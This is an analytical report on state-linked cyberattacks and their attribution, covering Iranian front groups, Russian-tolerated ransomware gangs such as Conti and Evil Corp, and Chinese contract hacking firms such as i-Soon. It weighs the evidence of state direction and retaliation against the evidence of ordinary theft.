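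The same month, hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. The public learned of it only in late August, from the Sunday Telegraph. The newspaper linked the hackers to Iran, but British officials had not publicly attributed the attack (Khaama Press, *Iranian-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant in Four-Day Cyberattack*). An energy ministry spokesperson said the wider system had never been at risk (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026), and a government source described the plant's output as less than a rounding error (Ynet, *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*).

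No front group is known to have boasted about attacking the British plant, which is odd if the aim was to frighten the public. If the attack was Iranian, it may have been a demonstration for the British government, which was letting American aircraft use British bases and could be expected to notice. It may also have been a test, or the attackers may not have known how small the plant was.

### The French refrigerators

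On the night of 11 October 2026 hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and food businesses, mostly supermarkets. Temperatures reached 50 degrees Celsius for about six hours, and the supermarket chain Intermarché alone reported losses of tens of millions of euros, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 fires broke out. The hackers also reached several small hydroelectric plants, where the effects were moderate.

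France blamed Shahid Kaveh on 9 November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) and Techniques de l'Ingénieur report the French agencies' reasons. The servers behind the attack had earlier scouted the kind of industrial equipment that the unit was known to have searched for in April. Investigators found traces of Farsi on the servers. The unit's propaganda outlet, CyberbanNews, publicised the attack from 13 October. Prosecutors added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran.

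Anyone can plant a few words of Farsi, and the refrigerators were already in the news by 13 October. The reused servers are harder to fake, because an impostor would have needed access to machines that Shahid Kaveh was already using. But outsiders have to trust the French agencies' judgement that the earlier scouting was Shahid Kaveh's work.

Some support for France's accusation comes from outside its government. In the spring, the Cyber Isnaad Front claimed to have sabotaged an Israeli food plant, an attack that the security company Profero attributed to the IRGC. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reported that the group released a video about that sabotage, with a taunt in French, in early October, just before the French attack. Microsoft had also privately linked Iran to the refrigerator hacks at least two weeks before France made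 its accusation, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*.

Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation baseless and one-sided (The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless*). An IRGC spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, warned Paris against an Israeli "false flag" and said the Guards don't target civilians, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard warns France of Israeli ‘false flag’ trap*. Neither the ministry nor Mohebbi offered another explanation for the servers.

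Retaliation for the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites is at most a distant motive for targeting France, which was not bombing Iran. ECFR points out that France, Britain and Germany had restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 and that the EU had listed the IRGC as a terrorist organisation in February 2026. But leaked documents from 2020 already listed France among Shahid Kaveh's possible targets, according to Outlook India, so the unit's interest predated both wars.

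In early November, similar attacks hit shops in at least 11 European countries, and hackers also struck refrigerators at French blood banks, but staff saved the blood. Some media suspected two Russian hacker groups, but the Kremlin denied any role, according to Lebanon24's *استهدفوا أنظمة التبريد بـ700 موقع فرنسي.. فرنسا تنشر صور 3 إيرانيين متهمين*.

### Delay or a softer response

Attacks claimed by front groups don't appear to have taken the longest to attribute, which suggests that front names didn't delay attribution. One of these was the July 2022 attack on Albania's government websites, claimed by a group called HomeLand Justice. Albania shelters members of the MEK, an Iranian exile group.

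| Attack | Front name | Public accusation against Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | Cutting Sword of Justice | Unnamed US officials, within about two months |
| US banks, 2011–2013 | Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters | Unnamed US officials, January 2013; indictment, March 2016 |
| Albania, July 2022 | HomeLand Justice | Albanian government, within about eight weeks |
| US water plants, November 2023 | CyberAv3ngers | US agencies, within about a week |
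| British power plant, July 2026 | None known | No official accusation by late August |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Unclear | No official accusation by 9 November |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Publicity on CyberbanNews | French government, after four weeks |

A front group can even make attribution faster. CyberAv3ngers used a distinctive name, a known type of target and a political slogan, so each attack helped investigators recognise the next one. The long delay in the bank case had more to do with policy than with doubt about who was responsible. The NSA was sure by April 2013, but Washington was then moving towards a nuclear agreement with Iran, and prosecutors unsealed the charges two months after that agreement took effect.

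It is harder to judge whether fronts soften the response, because the damage was modest and governments rarely use force over spoiled food or a blocked website. France no longer had any doubt by 9 November, yet it answered with arrest warrants and a call for sanctions. i24NEWS's *Iran* reported that Albania went further, breaking off diplomatic relations with Iran despite the front. The strongest evidence for softening comes from a case in which the government already wanted restraint. During the nuclear talks, the al-Qassam name allowed American officials to brief newspapers about Iran without committing the president to act.

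Fronts seem more useful for publicity. CyberAv3ngers and Predatory Sparrow can boast about an attack, which a government that denies it can't do, and their audiences at home may guess who is behind them. But the group has to give its own reason for the attack. In 2012 the Cutting Sword of Justice cited Saudi policy and the al-Qassam fighters cited a film. Neither presented its attack as retaliation for Stuxnet, so that message reached mainly the people who were reading Iran's communications.

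## Ransomware gangs that a state tolerates or directs

Ransomware gangs attack for money, whereas groups such as CyberAv3ngers attack, or claim to attack, to make a political point. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the victim the key, usually for cryptocurrency. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, because a company with good backups might otherwise refuse to pay. When a gang damages the rivals of the state that shelters it, the state benefits and can often truthfully deny ordering the attacks.

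### How the business works

Most large gangs divide the work. Developers write the software and run the websites where victims negotiate and pay. Affiliates, who are usually independent criminals, break into companies, run the developers' software there and keep most of the ransom. Launderers turn the cryptocurrency ransoms into money the gang can spend. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper from Britain's National Crime Agency, suggests that the Moscow gang's success owed more to laundering than to technical skill. Evil Corp set up front companies, employed lawyers and managed networks of people who moved the money. It extorted at least $300 million worldwide.

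The best inside view of a gang comes from Conti, another Russia-based group. In early 2022 a Ukrainian member, apparently angered by its leaders' support for Russia, leaked more than 60,000 internal messages. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) describes an organisation of 65 to 100 people with managers, testers and a payroll. Its recruiters searched job sites, and applicants typically did not learn during the interview that the work was illegal. Coders earned $1,000 to $2,500 a month. Conti cost an estimated $6 million a year to run and took in an estimated $180 million in 2021.

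A gang with that many staff needs a safe country. If each of 80 staff had a 1 per cent chance of arrest in a given year, the chance that police would catch at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 per cent, and one member's phone can expose the rest. Russians who stay at home face little risk from foreign police. The constitution forbids the extradition of citizens, and the FSB, Russia's internal security service, has no formal power to investigate crimes committed abroad, according to The Record's *Eduard Benderskiy*. Evil Corp's members could therefore work from offices in Moscow and go on group holidays.

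### What the state gets

A state that tolerates ransomware gangs gains a supply of hackers without paying their wages. It can also recruit from the gangs, since hackers who depend on officials' tolerance can't easily refuse a request. The gangs also already have access to thousands of foreign computers, some of which hold information a spy would want.

In 2017 American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with recruiting Alexsey Belan, a hacker who had fled to Russia after his arrest in Europe, to break into Yahoo. The 2014 breach compromised 500 million accounts, including those of journalists and of American and Russian officials. According to the indictment, the FSB told Belan about the American case against him and let him make money from the stolen data. The Kremlin denied any official involvement. A Canadian whom the officers had paid to break into individual accounts pleaded guilty.

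Tolerating gangs also gives a state something to bargain with. The government can arrest some of their members when a foreign government wants the arrests badly enough, and stop when relations sour. It can bargain this way without ordering any attacks.

### How good the Russian evidence is

The best-known evidence that Russia tolerates or directs ransomware gangs is also the weakest. Many Russian-language gangs don't attack Russian targets, and some write the exception into their software. Nershi and Grossman reproduce a list of 17 keyboard settings that one program checked for before running, shutting itself down if it found any of them. This shows that its developers feared the police at home or had some loyalty to their neighbours. But the list included the languages of Ukraine and Georgia, both of which Russia had fought. It looks more like an old custom among criminals in the former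 Soviet Union than a list of Moscow's allies, although the one setting from outside the former Soviet Union was Syrian Arabic, and Syria's government was a Russian ally.

Conti's messages are better evidence because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. In one exchange, a manager told the gang's boss, known as Stern, that the FSB wanted files from the research group Bellingcat about the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The two agreed to help because they were "patriots". A government insider also told Stern that police had reopened a case against Conti at Washington's request. The insider said nobody would investigate seriously but advised him to lie low for at least ten days. Gang members may exaggerate their official connections when they write to one another, and these exchanges show Conti and officials doing each other favours rather than officials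 commanding the gang. Nearly all the other messages concern ordinary business.

The evidence of state direction is strongest for Evil Corp. The National Crime Agency says Russia's intelligence services tasked the gang, before 2019, with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. The gang was linked to the services through its leader, Maksim Yakubets, and his father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB officer. In 2019, American authorities accused Yakubets of using his access to victims' computers to get confidential documents for the FSB. After the United States charged and sanctioned the gang that December, Benderskiy provided its senior members with security and kept the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

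The British paper names no operation that Evil Corp carried out on orders and relies partly on intelligence that outsiders can't check, but its claim is limited. Western officials told The Record that the case was exceptional, which is a reason to take it seriously but not to generalise from it.

Although nobody arrested Yakubets, the sanctions made it harder for Evil Corp to get victims to pay, according to the National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024). A company that pays a sanctioned gang can itself break the law. Evil Corp kept changing the name of its ransomware so that victims could go on paying, unlike the hackers working for Iran, who used front names to hide a government's role. Some members also turned to the software of a rival gang, LockBit.

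### Colonial Pipeline and the REvil arrests

In May 2021 ransomware attackers reached the business computers of Colonial, whose pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution for about five days, and petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. American investigators later seized 63.7 of them, or 85 per cent of the ransom. This was probably the affiliate's share, which suggests that the developers had already taken the other 15 per cent.

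The developers were DarkSide, a gang believed to operate from Russia or nearby. Three days after the attack, it published a statement saying that it was apolitical, that it wanted to make money and not to cause problems for society, and that it would check its affiliates' targets in future. Within a week it told the affiliates it was closing. A gang acting on a government's orders might have said the same, but DarkSide's panic makes more sense if it had not expected to shut down a pipeline.

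President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. He was objecting to toleration, on the principle that a state must stop serious harm to others from its soil. When he met President Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June, Biden gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits. Biden said he had asked Putin how he would feel if ransomware hit the pipelines from Russia's oil fields, and that Putin had answered that it would matter. Putin told reporters that most cyberattacks came from the United States.

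Weeks later REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. Biden called Putin and told him to act. The Kremlin replied that American agencies had sent it no requests in the previous month. The two leaders continued to hold semi-regular calls that covered ransomware, according to Axios' *Russian cybercrime is starting to rebound after war disruption* (2023).

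On 14 January 2022 the FSB announced that it had raided REvil at Washington's request and detained members of the gang. An American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The announcement came about six weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and many observers thought Moscow was trying to gain leverage over Western governments, though if so, it gained little.

Russian courts eventually convicted eight men. Four received prison terms in October 2024, mainly for illegally handling payments, and two also for using and distributing malware, according to Paganini's *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering* (2024). In June 2025 a court sentenced the other four to five years and released them at once. Their victims were mainly American, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. They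 had been tried for trafficking in stolen card data, and The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that the case did not concern REvil's ransomware attacks.

The release may not have been a favour, though it looks like one. Russian law generally counts a day in a pre-trial jail as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony, so the men's 41 months in custody would count as slightly more than five years. The charges are more revealing. Prosecutors would have needed American evidence to try the ransomware attacks, and after the invasion neither government had much reason to help the other.

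### Selective protection since 2023

Russia has since arrested more cybercriminals. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, argues that the state has moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing a market in which a criminal's protection depends on his political value. After Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in May 2024, Moscow gave up people it could spare and shielded the networks it found useful. According to SecurityWeek, the company dates the change to 2023 and thinks some arrests were staged as public examples.

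Selective arrests are hard to interpret, however, because a gang that stays free may have a protector, better security or a bribed policeman. They are good evidence of protection only where something else, such as Stern's tip-off, explains why police left a particular gang alone.

Recorded Future went further in its *2026 State of Security* (2026), where it said it had identified ransomware groups that take direct tasking from Russia's security services. It named none of them there. The company sells threat intelligence, so it has some incentive to alarm its readers, but the claim is plausible given the Evil Corp case. The European Union has sanctioned the Russian technology companies Media Land and ML.Cloud for allegedly leasing servers to ransomware gangs, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*.

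A government that wanted to reduce ransomware attacks might once have needed only a few phone calls, but it would now have to deal with many small gangs. Recorded Future counted 289 new kinds of ransomware in 2025, a third more than in 2024, most of them built from leaked code. Total ransom payments have fallen since 2023.

### Do the attacks follow politics?

Nershi and Grossman also tested whether the gangs' attacks follow the Kremlin's interests. They collected data on 4,194 victims that 55 gangs named between May 2019 and May 2022 on their leak sites, where gangs also publish stolen files. Eight of the gangs, with 1,910 victims, were based in Russia. For the six countries with the most victims, the researchers counted daily attacks and compared the months before a national election with other times. They controlled for differences between countries and for months when attacks were high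 everywhere. They also compared the Russia-based gangs with gangs outside Russia, because if elections only made victims more willing to pay, every gang should attack more.

| Period before the election | Extra attacks per day, Russia-based gangs | Extra attacks per day, other gangs | Rise in chance of at least one attack that day, Russia-based gangs | Rise in chance of at least one attack that day, other gangs |
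|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 | 6.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 | 10.2 points | 2.6 points |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 | 9.3 points | 0.9 points |

All the figures for the Russia-based gangs are statistically significant, and none of the others is. The paper describes the first column as a percentage rise in the chance of an attack, but the model predicts the number of attacks, so 0.27 means roughly one extra attack every four days in each country.

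A significant result for one set of gangs and an insignificant one for the other doesn't prove that the two sets differ. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the gap in the number of attacks is at most about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The gap in the probability of at least one attack is more convincing, at about two standard errors for the two-month period and 2.7 for the three-month one.

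There are other reasons for caution. The election test covers only February 2020 to April 2022, when Britain held no national election, so it rests on five elections in the other countries. One of these was Italy's presidential vote of January 2022, in which legislators and regional delegates chose the president. Some of the 47 comparison gangs are of unknown origin and may be Russian. Leak sites tend to leave out victims who paid quickly.

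The American election is the biggest difficulty for the study. More than half of the victims were in the United States, and Conti appeared in July 2020, four months before Americans voted. A new gang with mostly American victims would produce a rise in attacks before that election even if it had no political motive. The study's controls would not remove this effect, because they adjust for months that were busy in all six countries, not for a surge in one.

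Even if the rise is real, it doesn't look like an attempt to disrupt elections. Attacks on government bodies rose only slightly, and attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities fell. Most of the increase was in other sectors. Nershi and Grossman tentatively suggest that hackers hired by the Russian government to break into networks before elections reuse the same methods for their own thefts. That would be evidence that the state and the gangs share staff, but not that the state picks the gangs' victims. They also found no sign that Russia-based gangs attack richer companies, as they might if the state gave them better tools.

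### Iran's version

Iranian hackers have used ransomware partly as a disguise. Recorded Future says the group known as Agrius or BlackShadow passed off data-wiping attacks on Israeli targets as ransomware. Victims who think criminals have locked their files may spend days negotiating for a key that doesn't exist, and their government may treat the attack as a police matter.

Other Iranians have worked with real gangs. In August 2024 the FBI and other American agencies said that hackers who also spied for Iran's government had opened victims' networks to affiliates of the NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV gangs in return for a share of the ransom. The agencies believed the hackers hid their nationality from the gangs. They also judged that Tehran had probably not approved the ransomware work, since the hackers worried that the government was monitoring their cryptocurrency. This resembles the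 spillover that Nershi and Grossman suspect in Russia, and an outsider could easily have mistaken it for a state campaign.

A scheme called Pay2Key.I2P came closer to paying for attacks on particular victims. In July 2025 the Israeli security company Morphisec reported that the scheme was offering affiliates 80 per cent of the ransom, instead of the usual 70, for attacks on Iran's enemies, and linked the scheme to the same Iranian hackers. The operators pay this bonus out of their own commission, and only when an attack succeeds. They don't have to choose a target or know who the attacker is. It is unclear whether anyone in Iran's government approved the offer.

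### Reprisal or standing leverage

No Russian case shows a gang carrying out a state's reprisal for a particular attack, but the Conti gang did threaten reprisals. The day after the invasion of Ukraine, it promised to "strike back at the critical infrastructures of an enemy" if anyone attacked Russia, according to a message quoted by the consulting firm RSM. Conti's leaders soon softened the message, and then their chats leaked. The next government Conti crippled, that spring, was Costa Rica's, which had not attacked Russia.

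Ransomware attacks fell when Russia invaded Ukraine, although Western governments were arming Ukraine and freezing Russian assets, which made it an obvious time to use ransomware as a weapon. The insurer Corvus' *Decrease in Ransomware at the Start of the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* reports 30 per cent fewer claims in early 2022 than in the previous quarter. The consultancy S-RM (2023) lists sanctions, an unstable bitcoin price and a shortage of easily exploited software flaws among the likely reasons, and suggests that the Kremlin may have held some hackers back to avoid provoking retaliation. Attacks may also have fallen because Russia had put the gangs' hackers to work against Ukraine.

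The best statistical hint of reprisal comes from companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the invasion. Stanford's *New Paper*, a summary of a fuller version of Nershi and Grossman's study, reports that these companies were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months. The researchers call this a possible sign of retaliation. But a company in the news for leaving Russia was probably large, Western and able to pay, which would attract a gang anyway. Even if the motive was revenge, it was for closing shops and offices rather than for sabotage, and angry gang members could have chosen these targets without any word from the state.

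Iran's cases don't establish that a state has used ransomware to retaliate for an attack on strategic technology. An earlier ransomware campaign, also called Pay2Key, hit Israeli companies in late 2020, around the time Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was killed. But the Israeli security company Check Point had warned of it three weeks before, so his killing can't have started it. The 2025 bonus scheme could have served as a reprisal for that June's bombing, but it rewarded attacks on any enemy and did not depend on a particular grievance.

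Ransomware is a poor way to signal retaliation. Gangs attack American and European companies every day, so a victim cannot tell retaliation for a bombed laboratory from ordinary theft unless the sponsor explains, which gives up some deniability. But a state can use ransomware as leverage without explaining it. Biden raised ransomware with Putin because the attacks were already happening, and Moscow could offer arrests without admitting that it had ever wanted the attacks.

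## China's patriotic hackers and contracted intrusion firms

Russia tolerates gangs that rob its rivals for profit. Around 2000, China's government tolerated hackers who attacked American websites out of patriotism and cost the state nothing. Since then, its police and intelligence services have bought much of their hacking from private companies. The volunteers were responding to particular American acts, while the companies mostly steal information, so the two need to be assessed separately as channels for retaliation.

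### The volunteers of 1999 and 2001

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, but China's leaders believed it was deliberate, according to Wikipedia's *Cyberwarfare and China*. Chinese hackers defaced websites of the US Departments of Energy and the Interior, and a flood of emails kept the White House site offline for three days. Some of the hackers came to call themselves "honkers", a pun that replaces "black" in the Chinese word for hacker with "red".

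In April 2001 a US Navy spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. Nobody found the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 Americans after their emergency landing. Hackers in both countries spent a month defacing each other's government-related websites and blaming the other side for the collision, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 20 Most Infamous Cyberattacks of the 21st Century* (2015). Chinese groups announced a week of attacks starting on May Day. LinuxSecurity, a website for network administrators, reprinted an American warning about that week, which included the anniversary of the Belgrade bombing.

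Peng Yinan, one of the volunteers, described the campaign on a student forum two years later. He had founded a group called Javaphile at a Shanghai university's school of information security. He wrote that it wasn't a hacker organisation at first, but that after the collision other Chinese hackers declared a battle against America and he answered their call by joining the attack on the White House site, according to Popular Science's *Hackers* (2009).

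The government tolerated this campaign, the sixth that patriotic hackers had waged against various countries since 1997, according to EBSCO's *China's Cyber Invasion*. That August, Chinascope notes, the website of Xinhua, the state news agency, invited two representatives of the Red Hacker Alliance to answer readers' questions, which was closer to encouraging the hackers than tolerating them.

The state then seems to have reined the hackers in, but the evidence is thin. *Information Warfare* (2010), from the military news site StrategyPage, says that the hacker groups began to disband after 2001 and that the government "apparently" liked their talent but not their lack of discipline. Volunteer groups also break up without official orders. In 2002, hackers spent months in chat rooms discussing an attack for the first anniversary of the collision, while Beijing maintained that it had no control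 over them, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2002).

Beijing's claim was probably half true. The government polices the internet and the organisers had announced their campaign in advance, so it could have stopped them and chose not to. But nothing on record suggests that officials picked the websites, and although Beijing could perhaps restrain the volunteers, it could not direct them. Volunteer attacks continued. In 2005, during a quarrel between China and Japan, attackers shut down or defaced the sites of Tokyo's Yasukuni Shrine, the defence ministry and the police, according to *Freedom for Authoritarianism*, an essay on Chinese nationalism.

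As retaliation, the 2001 campaign achieved little. The American crew had gone home on 11 April, after Washington delivered a letter of regret, so the May attacks can't have influenced that settlement. American hackers hit back, and in StrategyPage's view the Chinese side suffered more damage.

### i-Soon and its customers

A contracted company can, in principle, take orders. The best evidence of how this works comes from i-Soon, a Chinese security company whose internal documents an anonymous user posted online on 16 February 2024. *Unmasking I-Soon*, an early analysis by the American security company SentinelOne, cautioned that the documents' authenticity was still unconfirmed. American prosecutors described much the same business a year later, which makes a forgery unlikely, though the prosecutors may have used the leak.

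i-Soon's website had listed the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police, as its first client, followed by 11 provincial-level security bureaus and some 40 city police departments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The leaked contracts were less grand. Drew Thompson, a former Pentagon official, found no client above provincial level, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. Only one contract was with the military, and it was also the only one classified as secret. A few were with the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency. The analyst Dakota Cary told The Record that the police are less likely to have skilled hackers of their own and so have to hire them.

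I-Soon's prices were modest. It earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *I-Soon GitHub Leak*. In one chat, an employee said a client was "not exactly interested" in NATO material, and a colleague who was short of money suggested lowering the price. Other employees complained about low pay and gambled on mahjong in the office.

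Clients periodically sent lists of targets, but the staff sometimes mixed them up. According to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), one employee told his boss that they had just broken into a university on the latest list, then learned that it wasn't listed. Clients therefore could not be sure that the company would attack only the targets they had requested.

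In March 2025 American prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two police officers. According to the US Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), the company sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 police and state security bureaus in 31 provinces and municipalities, and charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. Its alleged targets included a large American religious organisation, news outlets critical of the Communist Party and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. All ten defendants were at large when the charges were unsealed. Beijing has repeatedly denied involvement in offensive hacking.

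### Tasked work and theft on speculation

Prosecutors say the company earned money in two ways. In tasked work, an officer named a victim and paid the company to break in. In speculative theft, its hackers broke in wherever they could, looked for something to sell and offered it to government clients. The security company HarfangLab found the same practice in the leaked documents.

Two freelancers charged at the same time, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, show how widely hackers can steal data on speculation. Prosecutors say that they and their accomplices stole from American technology companies, law firms, defence contractors and hospitals, and that only some of their customers had links to the Chinese state. Zhou allegedly used i-Soon to sell data that Yin had stolen. Schneier on Security's *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (2025) reports that Yin told a colleague in messages that he wanted to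 "break into a big target" so that he could afford a car. Prosecutors also accuse Yin of taking part in the 2024 breach of the US Treasury.

| | Tasked work | Speculative theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the victim | An officer | The hacker |
| What the state pays for | The break-in | The data, if a bureau wants them |
| What the choice of victim reveals | What some bureau wanted | What the hacker hoped to sell |
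| What investigators still have to find out | Which bureau gave the order | Whether any bureau knew before it bought |

When hackers break into networks speculatively, hoping to sell the data later, the choice of victim is a less reliable clue to who wanted the attack. If a hacker breaks into 100 networks and sells data from two, the other 98 victims may look for Beijing's reason for targeting them when there isn't one. SentinelOne's researchers concluded from the leak that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones, according to Global Security Mag's *Unmasking I-Soon*.

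In the Treasury case, investigators traced the servers behind the breach to an account that Yin and his accomplices had set up, which is good evidence that they carried it out. It is less clear who ordered it. In the same Justice Department announcement, a prosecutor said that the defendants had been "hacking for the Chinese government for years", while the department described their motives as financial. Both can be true if the state is a regular customer, in which case Beijing could truthfully deny ordering the break-in even though the hackers did it for its money.

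### The firms behind Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Microsoft gives Chinese hacking groups names ending in "Typhoon", and American agencies have connected two of these groups with named companies. In September 2024 the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices that one group, Flax Typhoon, had used to hide its origin. The FBI linked the network to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company with government contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned the company in January 2025. Britain sanctioned it and i-Soon in December 2025, according to ITPro's *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers*.

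Even so, some of the company's tools stayed online. On 8 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the seizure of web domains behind two of them (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools*, 2026). One tool searched networks for weaknesses and the other helped plant malicious software on victims' computers, including those of about 20 Taiwanese universities. Prosecutors announced no charges. The company had earlier said that the allegations against it had no factual basis, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*.

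A detail in the accompanying advisory suggests that a customer was involved. The company is in Beijing, but in some cases only internet addresses in Xiamen, a port facing Taiwan, could open the stolen data, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*. This narrows the search for the customer but doesn't identify it. The agencies also warned that the security industry's names for hacking groups may not match the government's attributions one to one.

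Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications networks in the United States and elsewhere. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links it to the MSS, and CISA (2025) and its foreign partners described overlapping activity as long-term access for espionage. American agencies associate the Chinese company Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie with the group. DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reported that a congressional investigation found that routes to Salt Typhoon servers ran through a Chinese state-owned carrier's network. This is weaker evidence, because a carrier can pass on traffic without knowing what it contains.

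Several of these companies share customers. In *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026), the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force attribute a group called QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei, a company founded in 2018 whose hackers include former soldiers. They report that the company did business with one MSS unit that had also dealt with Zhixin Ruijie, and with another that had given i-Soon two contracts in 2019. QTFY's hackers also traded software flaws and access to victims' networks with freelancers.

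Government staff in four parts of China appear to have used a relay network that QTFY built to disguise the origin of attacks. When an officer breaks in through such a network, the trail leads first to the company, much as the trail from Iran's Emennet Pasargad's rented servers led to a sham web host.

The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over 'state-sponsored' charges* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department revised its statement two days after announcing the hacking accusation, clarifying that the prominent organisations it had named were targets rather than confirmed victims. The joint advisory had already listed several of the attempts as unsuccessful. The correction doesn't undermine the link to the Nanjing company, but it helped Beijing argue that Washington was exaggerating.

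### One flaw in Microsoft Exchange

In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software. The FBI counted more than 12,700 American organisations hit by the campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese National Extradited Over Silk Typhoon Cyber Campaign* reported that the intruders installed hidden programs that let them return, and that hundreds of systems remained exposed even after Microsoft released patches.

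American prosecutors accuse Xu Zewei, an employee of Shanghai Powerock, of hacking on the orders of the Shanghai bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The US Justice Department calls Powerock one of many companies that hacked for the Chinese government (*Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*). Italy arrested Xu in July 2025 and extradited him in April 2026, a decision Beijing criticised. He pleaded not guilty and says the police detained the wrong man, according to Cluley (2026), in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*.

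Like Powerock, the Chinese company QTFY used an Exchange exploit that month, according to the joint advisory. It is unclear how QTFY got the exploit. It may have come through the freelance market where QTFY traded, or from the state, since as of September 2021 a Chinese government testing centre was passing newly found software flaws to the MSS before publication.

Sharing a method makes each user harder to identify, because finding the exploit on a server no longer points to one group. It also spreads the damage, because every group with the exploit has a reason to use it before the victims repair their servers, even if an officer wants only the emails of a few virologists and policymakers. Prosecutors allege that Xu's instructions were narrow, yet thousands of other organisations were left open to intrusion. A sponsor could hardly send a measured warning this way, since the victim would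 count the other groups' break-ins as part of it.

### Espionage or reprisal

China's patriotic hackers retaliated for the bombing of an embassy and the loss of a pilot, not for an attack on Chinese technology, and they did so without any known order. The case against the contracted firms is almost entirely about espionage and the surveillance of critics. These firms have little business reason to retaliate, because i-Soon was paid for data and a wiped computer leaves none to sell. Retaliation also has to be noticed by the victim to succeed, which conflicts with the secrecy that spying requires.

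Volt Typhoon is the main reason to doubt that this account is complete. According to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026), the group broke into American critical infrastructure for potential sabotage and hid behind a network of hijacked devices, which the US government disrupted in December 2023. Uren ties the networks used by Flax Typhoon and QTFY to private companies but names none for Volt Typhoon, so the group may not be a proxy. In October 2026, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that hackers tied to Beijing were getting into such infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing" (ExecutiveGov, *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*).

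Preparing sabotage for a future conflict is a threat rather than a reprisal. According to Wikipedia, there were no public reports as of mid-2024 of a Chinese cyberattack on the scale of Stuxnet. The American warnings of August and October 2026 describe scanning, theft and hidden access, but not destruction.

China also says it is a victim. In October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. In August 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the Americans had positioned themselves to disrupt the centre and complained that Washington had never responded, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. If the accusation is true, the attack is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the sabotage at Natanz, though China has not reported comparable damage.

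No reprisal for it is publicly known. The joint advisory's timeline of QTFY's activity, which the agencies call a sample, allows a rough check. It has 20 entries from the seven and a half years before the MSS made its accusation and three from the ten months after. The three later entries, from February to June 2026, include attempts on a water district, the US Senate and an election system. They resemble earlier entries, which include scans of an election system in 2019 and a power company in March 2025. The timeline shows no sign of a change after the accusation, though the sample is too small to rule one out.

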